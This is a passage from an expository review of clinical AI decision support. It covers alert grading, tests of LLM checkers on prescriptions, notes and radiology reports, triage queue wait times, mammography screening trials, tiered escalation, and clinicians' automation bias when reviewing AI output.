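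The usual remedy is to grade flags by severity and let only the top grade interrupt. The Shanghai system has three grades. A reminder notifies the doctor, who can issue the prescription anyway. A warning requires her to revise it or document a reason. A mandatory flag blocks the prescription until she revises it. Tang and colleagues report how often a flagged prescription was not issued:

- **Reminder:** 517 of 52,146 (1%)
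- **Warning:** 37,039 of 68,341 (54%)
- **Mandatory:** 3,321 of 3,427 (97%)

Doctors could not bypass the block, so the 97% mostly reflects the design and does not show that they agreed with the flag. The 1% is more informative. A notice that requires no response from the doctor has almost no effect, although doctors may have been right to ignore some of those reminders.

Interruptions use up attention, so they should be reserved for flags that concern severe harm and are likely to be right. If 12 of the 121 flags in the first column belong to the top grade and 9 of those are correct, three in four interruptions are worthwhile, and the doctor has reason to keep reading them. The other 109 flags, which include 15 real problems, go into a list beside the plan. If doctors treat the list as they treated the reminders in Shanghai, most of those problems will remain uncorrected. Grading therefore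 moves some of the risk from the detector to whoever sets the grades. A colour can serve as the grade, as in the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, where red marked documented information that the model classified as incorrect or harmful.

The Shanghai system also sends some disputed warnings to a pharmacist, but the prescription goes through if she doesn't respond within 30 seconds. This works like the five o'clock veto but allows much less time, which makes it hard to call it review.

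### Tests on prescriptions

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested an LLM as a prescription checker, alone and alongside pharmacists. They adapted 91 errors from hospital reports and placed them in 40 invented cases across 16 specialties. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output and a different set without it. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and created no new risk.

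Pharmacists using the model found 61% of the problems, compared with 46% for pharmacists working without it. The model alone had scored 51% when the investigators were choosing between models. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six participants. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52% and pharmacists using it found 66%.

Only 35% of the problems the model named during that selection stage were real, even though the cases averaged more than two errors each. The share would presumably be lower on a ward where most prescriptions are correct. Giving the model drug monographs and hospital protocols to search did not improve it. Ong and colleagues did not compare the model with an ordinary rule-based checker, because these checkers differ so much between hospitals, so the study cannot show that an LLM does better than hospitals'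 existing software.

Dosing was the exception to the general improvement. Pharmacists caught 52% of the dosing errors alone, but only 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing conventions vary between regions and institutions and that the model had learned from general text. Dose limits are also the easiest thing for fixed rules to check, so if this result holds up, it favours leaving them to rules.

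### Tests on clinical notes

The standard test for errors in notes is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,848 clinical texts. Each text contains at most one planted error, in the diagnosis, the next step in management, the drug, another treatment or the organism causing an infection. Most are exam questions rewritten as notes, with a wrong answer inserted. The other 488 are real notes from Seattle hospitals. In half of these, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one, which had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

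Finding the error in an altered Seattle note is closer to what a mismatch checker does, because the note contains the evidence against it. An exam text can be consistent and still contain the wrong treatment, so finding the error there takes medical knowledge.

In the first tests, the best model correctly judged whether a text contained an error 70% of the time. Two doctors, who covered 569 of the 925 test notes, scored 80% and 72%. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill report that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 66.9% with the original instructions and 78.5% after software rewrote them. On the Seattle notes alone, its score rose from 57.6% to 72.9%, still below both doctors' scores (76% and 77%).

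Much of the improvement came from fewer false flags. The original instructions hardly explained what should count as an error, while the rewritten ones told the model to accept reasonable variations in practice. With the original instructions, Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, flagged 76% of the error-free exam texts. Such false flags have a limited effect on MEDEC scores because about half of its test notes contain an error. Among the thousand plans, the same rate would produce about 739 false flags.

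Models also miss conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to detect. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians consistently noticed subtle causal inconsistencies that models overlooked, such as a treatment recommendation that did not fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. OpenAI's o1-mini missed this inconsistency, while GPT-4.1 found it when given relevant examples. *MedErrBench* (2026) reports that research in this area depends mostly on the MEDEC benchmark, which is in one language and leaves out many types of error.

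### Tests on radiology reports

The largest test used real errors instead of planted ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, collected 95,582 routine reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists found errors in 4.6% of them, including findings missing from the conclusion, contradictions, confusion of left and right, wrong words and wrong units. The chosen model, Qwen3, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, and 90% of its flags were correct.

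That last figure is far above the 20% in the thousand plans, although errors are almost as rare in the reports. The difference comes from Qwen3's higher specificity. The rounded results imply only about 500 false flags on more than 91,000 clean reports. Qwen3 did worse on contradictions than on slips such as a misnumbered conclusion, and a quarter of its contradiction flags were wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy across categories, fell from 0.98 to 0.94 at a second hospital.

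On 300 reports that all contained errors, Qwen3 categorised 96% of the errors correctly, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. The task was proofreading, and the radiologists had neither the images nor the patients' histories. Wang and colleagues ran the model on past reports, so nobody acted on its flags, and they did not grade the errors by clinical importance. The model could not detect abnormalities that the radiologist had missed on the scan.

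Detection rates are much lower for planted errors that require medical reasoning. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026), Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues made four altered versions of each of 256 reports, and GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of them. It found 72% to 85% of the inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. In MRI reports, it caught 49% of the findings placed in the wrong part of the body.

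The two studies used different models and instructions, so the gap between their results doesn't come only from the errors. Still, a contradiction between two sentences is easier to find from text than a single sentence that cannot be true. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues tested only reports with errors, so their study gives no false-flag rate, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100% for detection.

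### When no warning appears

A plan may have no flag because it is sound, no rule covers the problem, the relevant fact is missing from the record, or the model overlooked the problem. These cases look the same on the screen, and a busy clinician may take any of them for approval.

The Shanghai system explicitly approved every prescription that complied with its rules, marking it as "rational". Early in 2024, it flagged only two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. Pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April, and in May the system flagged 3,022 prescriptions for this reason, 27% of everything it flagged that month. Doctors had probably not changed their habits in a month, so thousands of similar prescriptions must have passed as rational before. Doctors seem to have largely accepted the new rule, since 85% of the prescriptions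 flagged for the spray during the year were not issued.

The absence of a warning is weakest as evidence that a note is correct when the possible error is an omission. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and asked LLM checkers to score both against the consultation transcript. Eight checker designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On single notes, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

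Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it no text to examine. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The work is a preprint, and Fox works for a vendor, Composo.

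Of the thousand plans, 879 are unflagged, and six of these contain a serious mismatch. The risk in an unflagged plan is therefore 0.7%, compared with 3% across all the plans, so a doctor could reasonably spend less time on the unflagged ones. Problems arise if she stops checking them and has also grown tired of the flags. Suppose she would find 15 of the 30 mismatches without software. If she acts on all 24 correct flags and still finds half of the remaining 6, she catches 27. If she acts on the flags but doesn't check the unflagged plans, she catches 24, which is still a clear improvement. But if she also dismisses half of the correct flags unread, she catches 12, fewer than she would have found alone.

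The dosing result from Ong and colleagues could be a small example of this. Pharmacists may have checked doses less carefully when the model raised no concern, or they may have followed wrong advice about them. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

A checker that finds no mismatch could at least list what it compared, so that the lack of a warning is easier to interpret. From a message such as "Dose checked against last week's kidney result; no allergy information found", the doctor can see that allergies still need checking, which a blank screen or a green tick would not show.

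## Prioritising cases for escalation

In the knee visit, the system marked the man's case for a senior doctor because his kidney result had dropped from 61 to 38. How much the mark helps him depends on how she works. If she reads every case on a list, the mark moves his towards the top. If the mark sends a message to her phone, it interrupts her. If she reads only marked cases, she would not see his without it.

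Zabolotnii and colleagues allow a system at their middle level to "prioritize escalation", a phrase that covers reordering cases, sending alerts and filtering cases out. These differ most in what happens when the system misses a patient. If it reorders the list, the senior doctor still reads the patient's case, but later. If it fails to send an alert, the patient gets the same care as without the software, provided staff have not come to rely on it. If it filters the case out, nobody reads it. Evidence that reordering is safe therefore only weakly supports filtering.

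### A queue with one reader

Suppose one doctor reads cases that arrive at random. A case takes her 10 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed reading times (many short and a few very long), and she is busy 80% of the time. If she reads cases in order of arrival, the average wait before she opens one is 40 minutes. If software flags 20% of the cases and she reads those first, always finishing her current case before starting another, flagged cases wait about 9.5 minutes on average and the rest about 48.

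Write *S* for the average reading time, *ρ* for the share of time she is busy and *f* for the share of cases flagged, and assume that flagged cases take no longer to read than others. The average waits are:

- **In order of arrival:** ρS ÷ (1 − ρ) = 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes
- **Flagged:** ρS ÷ (1 − fρ) = 8 ÷ 0.84 = 9.5 minutes
- **Unflagged:** ρS ÷ [(1 − fρ) × (1 − ρ)] = 8 ÷ 0.168 = 47.6 minutes

The 8 minutes in each line is the average time a new case waits for the doctor to finish the one she already has open. There is an 80% chance that she is reading a case when the new one arrives, and if she is, she needs another 10 minutes on average to finish it. The 0.84 is the share of her time left after flagged cases, which take up 16% of her day.

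These formulas are a special case of more general ones that cover any number of priority classes. The general formulas are in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The general formulas are the ones to use for checking the numbers, because the paper's simpler pair for two classes is under the wrong heading. The heading is for readers who finish the case in hand, but the pair gives the waits for a reader who leaves that case as soon as a flagged one arrives.

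| | Flagged cases wait | Unflagged cases wait |
|---|---|---|
| No flags, order of arrival | – | 40 min |
| 20% flagged, reader finishes the case in hand | 9.5 min | 47.6 min |
| 20% flagged, reader interrupts it | 1.9 min | 49.5 min |
| 50% flagged, reader finishes the case in hand | 13.3 min | 66.7 min |

The average wait over all cases is 40 minutes in every row. Reordering gives the doctor no extra time, so flagged patients wait less only because others wait longer. This is worthwhile if the others can wait, but some of them are urgent cases that the system missed. Their wait rises from 40 minutes to nearly 48, because they are now behind flagged cases that may include false alarms. If the doctor is busy 95% of the time, their wait rises from 190 minutes to 235.

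Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, also from the FDA, combine the two waits into one figure for patients who have the disease:

average wait with the disease = sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait

At a sensitivity of 90%, the average wait for urgent patients in the example is 13.3 minutes. A hospital could truthfully report that urgent patients wait 27 minutes less on average, even though one in ten of them waits longer than before. At a sensitivity of 20%, the average wait is 40 minutes, the same as before, because software that flags a fifth of all cases and catches a fifth of the urgent ones does no better than chance.

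The summary chart in the same paper shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes per diseased patient in a similar clinic where the reader interrupts. The text gives the saving as "about an hour", which cannot be right because the average wait was only 40 minutes. Reordering saves little in a quiet clinic. When the reader is busy 30% of the time, cases wait about 4 minutes on average, and no reordering can save more than that.

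### Urgent conditions that no software looks for

The FDA has cleared more than 87 of these triage devices for medical images, and most look for a single condition. However accurate the device is, it does not flag a patient with a different emergency, who then waits behind flagged patients just as a missed case would. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading brain scans from patients with one of three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, bleeding under the brain's outer lining (subdural), or bleeding in the space around the brain (subarachnoid). One device looked for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding. Patients with either of those conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid bleeding waited considerably longer because their scans dropped behind both flagged groups.

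Some patients with subarachnoid bleeding moved up the list because the subdural software, which examined the same kind of scan, wrongly flagged a few of their scans. Making that software less specific therefore helped these patients but hurt the patients it was meant for. A manufacturer that studies only the target condition would miss both effects.

A department with several devices must also decide whether to put all flagged scans in one priority queue or rank them by condition. In the simulations, ranking saved more time for the top-ranked condition and less for those below it. It barely helped patients with subarachnoid bleeding, who stayed last either way.

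These results come from a model with a single radiologist, which shows the largest likely gains and delays. The investigators ranked the conditions for illustration and had to guess how many scans of each kind a clinic reads. No hospital has yet supplied data to check the version of the model with several devices.

### Radiology worklists in practice

Field evidence exists for a single device, triage software from the company Aidoc. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,252 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at an academic hospital in Chicago. It compared the time from scan to first report before and after the hospital installed the software. In working hours, the average for patients who had a clot fell by 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6), from 68.9 to 46.7. On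 nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, which could easily be chance, and the median rose slightly.

The pattern fits the queue example, since exams arrived faster in working hours and left a larger backlog to reorder. The investigators also ran the FDA's queueing model on the hospital's workload, and it predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them. These predictions agree with the observed results, but the agreement depends on assuming that three radiologists were reading at a time, because nobody had recorded the actual number. Staff said it was usually three or four, and with four the predicted saving in working hours falls almost to zero.

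A comparison of two periods is also weaker than a randomised trial. The later period began around the end of 2019, so it overlapped with the pandemic, when much else about hospital work changed. The analysis left out 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because staff had entered a completion time later than the report's.

Workload partly explains why earlier studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues list three studies of suspected clots, with savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes, of which only the last was statistically significant. For clots found by chance on scans done for another reason, one hospital cut the median time to a report from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, whereas another saw no significant change. Software can save a great deal of time where routine scans sit unread for most of a week, but few departments that report within the hour could expect similar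 savings.

In the Chicago data, this one device would have added almost no delay for the clots it missed. Scans showing a clot made up only 0.3% of everything those radiologists read, and even with false alarms the software would have flagged about one exam in 200. At that share, the formula puts the wait for an unflagged case at 40.2 minutes instead of 40. The delay becomes serious when flagged cases fill a large part of the list, as they might on a list of head scans or in a department that runs a dozen devices.

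These results don't show that patients did better, because the Chicago study followed cases only as far as the report. The 2023 FDA paper cites an estimate that treating stroke patients 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of them with less disability, and assumes the benefit is proportional to the time the software saves. That holds only if treatment starts sooner by the same amount. If the team that removes clots takes an hour to assemble, a report that arrives 20 minutes earlier may not get the patient treated any sooner.

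### Mammograms and the MASAI trial

Unlike radiology worklists, mammography has a large randomised trial that counted missed cancers. The trial, MASAI, compared AI-supported reading with the standard arrangement in Sweden's public breast screening programme, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms for single or double reading by risk score and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

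In MASAI, a human still reviewed every woman's mammogram, and the AI decided which mammograms got a second reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, roughly one mammogram in eight was still read twice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. The panel's paper gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

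Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some might never have caused problems, and a detection rate does not measure how many cancers readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, with interval cancers as the main measure. It defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

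The trial was designed to test whether AI support was non-inferior to standard reading, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance, and AI support met that criterion. The 12% reduction in interval cancers does not establish that AI prevents them. Sensitivity did improve significantly, by 6.7 percentage points from the 73.8% that epocrates reports for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

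The MASAI trial is the best evidence in this section, and it supports a fairly specific arrangement. Radiologists had both the marks and the sorting, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, while the sorting only saved time. The trial also did not test what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* is a retrospective study in which a newer version of a commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, and an older version to 87.1%. If people had read only the top-scoring mammograms, they would have missed between one in 15 and one in 8 of these cancers. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the software could have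 flagged many cancers that people had missed.

A screening programme can get that second benefit without the loss if the AI can only add cases for escalation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. This saves no reading time, which is presumably why programmes short of radiologists find the MASAI design more attractive.

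### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

An alert about sepsis or sudden deterioration is about a patient ward staff are already caring for, so there is no list to reorder. A false alert takes up a nurse's or doctor's time and adds to alert fatigue.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of such a system, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It checked a model from the health-record company Epic against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and 33% of those with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of all stays and 12% of flagged ones, so the model did better than flagging patients at random, but staff would have had to check about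 eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the current product. Each hospital that tunes the model ends up with a somewhat different version, so it has to test its own rather than rely on good results from another hospital.

In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a different system, TREWS, at five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Prompt attention may well have saved some patients,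 but response times were not randomised, and clinicians may respond fastest when sepsis is easy to recognise and treat. The comparison covers only flagged patients, so it cannot show how those without an alert fared.

### Tiers of models

Hospitals have the same problem with text on a larger scale, because they receive far more messages and documents than their senior staff can read. Zabolotnii and colleagues address this with their hierarchy of cheap, mid-priced and strong models. In an invented example, a group of clinics receives 10,000 patient messages a month, 100 of them urgent. Suppose the three tiers pass on 95%, 90% and 95% of the urgent messages that reach them, and 30%, 20% and 20% of the others.

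| | Urgent messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 9,900 |
| After the cheap model | 95 | 2,970 |
| After the mid-priced model | 86 | 594 |
| After the strongest model | 81 | 119 |

Clinicians read 200 messages instead of 10,000, and two in five of those are urgent, a far higher proportion than most alert systems achieve. However, 19 urgent messages never reach a clinician. Each tier seems accurate by itself, but a message has to get through all of them, so the losses compound. Even a flawless final model would raise the number of urgent messages clinicians read only to 86.

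Zabolotnii and colleagues cite *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system of this general kind, built from LLMs that play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. One model picks the roles a case needs, and another assigns each role to one of three tiers. Each role-playing model then gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A case moves to the next tier if any of these models recommends it or the tier jointly agrees to it, although the tier above can refuse the case and send it back with comments. A last model reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

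With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the tiered system scored highest on all five safety benchmarks in the main comparison, though most of its leads were small. On one general safety test it scored 92.0 against 91.3 for the runner-up, with a spread of about 2 points on each figure. Its clearest lead was on medical triage, where it reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods and 53.2% for a single model with no special instructions. An accuracy of 62% is still low for deciding how urgently somebody needs care. In a small additional study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

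When Kim and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, safety fell most without the lowest tier. Putting the more advanced models in the early tiers improved performance by over 2% compared with less favourable arrangements. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite this study for tiered escalation but recommend starting with cheap models, whereas its results favour starting with stronger ones. The message example suggests this is because later tiers cannot correct mistakes in cases that earlier tiers do not pass on. However, the two designs differ, and the benchmarks did not involve patients or a hospital's budget. A hospital with millions of documents may have no choice but to start with a cheap model, in which case it should set that model to pass on nearly all doubtful cases and accept more work in the later tiers.

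The study's system often reported high confidence when it requested human oversight. Most requests with confidence above 0.90 involved cases it had rated as high or critical risk. Escalating cases only when the model was unsure would have kept many of these from a clinician.

### Cases that nobody reviews

For cases like the 19 lost messages, the model hierarchy departs from the rule that a human reviews all outputs. Zabolotnii and colleagues escalate only "genuinely high-risk, unresolved, or high-stakes situations" to a human, and none of their proposed metrics counts urgent cases that a lower tier wrongly held back.

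The harm from the 19 emergencies the system misses depends on what happened before it was introduced. If nobody had been rereading the 10,000 messages for missed emergencies, bringing 81 of them to a clinician is a gain, and the other 19 are no worse off. If a nurse used to read all the messages and now reads only the 200, the 19 may be a loss, minus the number she would have overlooked herself. The system is then closing cases without anyone's approval, which fits the highest level of authority in the three-level scheme much better than the middle one.

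A clinic can measure the loss by having clinicians read a random sample of the discarded messages. The sample has to be random, because messages that come back through complaints or bad outcomes are not typical of the rest. Mixing the sampled messages with the flagged ones also helps, so the clinicians do not know which are which.

Misses are hard to measure because they are rare. The filter discards 9,800 messages, of which 19 are urgent, or about one in 500. A clinician who reads a random 500 of the discarded messages each month will find one urgent message on average, and none in more than a third of months. Finding none is weak evidence that the filter works well, because when a random sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). For 500 messages that is 0.6%, or 59 urgent messages among the 9,800,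 so the filter's sensitivity could be as low as 58%, although it is actually 81%.

At three minutes a message, reading the monthly sample of discarded messages takes 25 hours, and reading the 200 flagged messages takes 10. Checking the filter takes longer than using it, but the two tasks together take far less than the 500 hours needed to read every message. After a year the clinician will have read 6,000 discarded messages and found about 12 urgent ones. The clinic could then estimate that the filter misses between 10 and 34 urgent messages a month, which puts its sensitivity between 70% and 89%. This assumes that neither the models nor the messages changed during the year.

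Reading a sample of 500 of the 9,800 discarded messages helps a clinician estimate how many are urgent, but catches only about one in 20 of the urgent ones. The clinic could catch more of them in the same hours by concentrating on messages that only just failed to get through. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a randomised trial of a similar idea. Among women whose mammograms had been judged clear, the investigators invited the 6.9% with the highest AI scores to take part, then gave half of the participants an MRI scan.

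A search guided by the system's own score cannot find cases about which the system was confidently wrong. In the mammography study that compared two versions of a model, more than half of the interval cancers had not received the top score. A clinic that checks the near misses would still need to check a smaller random sample of the rest.

A clinic could also check the filter against patient outcomes, without rereading the discarded messages. MASAI could count missed cancers because doctors eventually diagnosed them, and a clinic could look for patients who went to hospital within a week of sending a message that the filter had discarded. This check would include some visits unrelated to the message and overlook urgent messages that never led to a visit. The results would also come too late for the patients concerned.

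## Whether human review catches the system's errors

Clinicians do not review messages that a filter discards. When an output does reach a clinician, she may still accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm. If the man with the painful knee had been a heavy drinker with a damaged liver, an ordinary dose of paracetamol might have hurt him, and the doctor's review was the last check before the pharmacy. If she had dismissed the warning and prescribed naproxen, her own decision would have caused any harm that followed.

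### What a review needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs the evidence behind an output, enough time to check it, and enough competence to judge the question without the system. A doctor told only to "avoid naproxen" has nothing to check, but if the warning includes "kidney function 38 last week, 61 in the spring", she can confirm both results in seconds. A family doctor can weigh naproxen against a kidney result, but she may be unable to tell a good chemotherapy dose from a bad one, in which case her approval would add little.

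Doctors need to be able to refuse a recommendation in practice as well as on paper. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a typed reason and a call to a manager, the clinic is steering them towards accepting. The clinic also needs a record of what the screen showed, what the doctor decided and why, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a rejection was considered or reflexive.

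*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) borrows three related conditions from earlier work. A clinician must be able to detect an error and to correct it without disproportionate effort, and a wrong suggestion must not by itself close off other diagnoses or trigger an action. The last condition limits the damage from errors that the reviewer misses. The framework is a proposal, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

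Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a spot that software has circled on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a model gives in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this difference as an untested explanation of why AI has helped doctors in trials of detection but did not measurably help them in the first Goh trial.

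### A thousand reviewed cases

Suppose that a clinician working alone makes an error in 120 of 1,000 cases, and that the system makes one in 50. She reviews every output, accepts 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones, and uses her own judgement whenever she rejects. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, her own judgement is wrong 12% of the time, and these errors remain:

- **Wrong outputs that she accepts:** 50 × 40% = 20
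- **Wrong outputs that she rejects, only to make an error herself:** 30 × 12% = 3.6
- **Right outputs that she rejects and replaces with an error:** 95 × 12% = 11.4

The total is 35 errors, fewer than the clinician or the system makes alone. If she accepts 90% of the wrong outputs too, the total is 57. That is less than half the number she would make unaided, but more than the 50 the system makes without review.

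The total of 35 is probably too low, because the same cases tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose the reviewer would make 25 of the system's 50 errors herself, instead of the 6 expected by chance, while still making 120 overall. Those 25 cases go wrong whether or not she accepts the output, and the total rises to about 45. The total of 57 stays the same, because a reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often is not using her judgement to tell them apart, so it makes no difference which cases she would get wrong herself.

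A doctor's blind spots also affect which outputs she rejects, and this effect matters more. She usually rejects an output because she has another answer in mind. If only one answer is right and the system has given it, her answer is wrong, so all 95 of the right outputs she rejects end in errors, rather than only 11.

| Errors left per 1,000 cases | She accepts 40% of wrong outputs | She accepts 90% of wrong outputs |
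|---|---|---|
| Her errors are unrelated to the system's | 35 | 57 |
| She would make half of the system's errors herself | 45 | 57 |
| Every right output that she rejects ends in an error | 119 | 141 |

In the bottom row, review either cancels nearly all of the system's benefit or leaves patients worse off than they would be with the clinician alone. Diagnosis is often similar to the case in that row. Treatment usually allows more latitude, since two different plans may both be acceptable.

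### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most cited experiment on automation bias in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

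Those falls are alarming, but the AI was fictitious, nothing depended on the readings, and no clinic would keep software that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work. This weakness is not specific to AI advice. The same review cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice did similar damage under both labels.

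Readers can also miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included far more AI errors than usual, but it supports the earlier worry that doctors will treat an unflagged case as cleared.

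Errors in AI advice can worsen diagnostic reasoning even among physicians trained to evaluate it critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. Half of the physicians received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with errors deliberately added in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

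The loss on the faulty cases was probably larger than that. The score covers all six cases, so if the three sound pieces of advice did no harm, the three faulty ones lowered scores on their cases by about 28 points each. And according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. Every physician in the trial had taken the course and had access to advice, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped a little or whether faulty advice was worse than none.

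*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from a simulated intensive care unit, where 38 physicians each treated six mannequin patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to administer it. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two that were dangerously high or low.

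Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract reports 92% because it also counts cases where physicians let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion, which assumes that the senior doctor would have stopped it. Conditions favoured the physicians, who had no time pressure and were shown extreme doses in the unsafe recommendations. Even so, they did not stop 13 of the 76, and a nurse following a script then persuaded two junior doctors not to stop an unsafe recommendation.

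Prepared text may be harder to review than a dose, because an error can appear in an otherwise good paragraph. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some with errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

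*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 commentary, cites an older study of automated readings of heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The acceptance rate was lower than in most of the experiments, but these errors reached patients.

### Rejecting good advice

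A study of eardrum images suggests that doctors can make more errors by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten residents at a Korean hospital to classify 100 images as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, the same doctors read the images again with an AI system's answers beside them. Across 1,300 pairs of readings, errors fell from 467 to 129, as the doctors corrected 384 errors and introduced 46.

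Wrong advice can explain at most 13 of the 46 new errors. In the other 33, the doctor's first diagnosis was right and the AI's answer on the screen agreed with it, but the doctor changed it to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency between one reading and the next.

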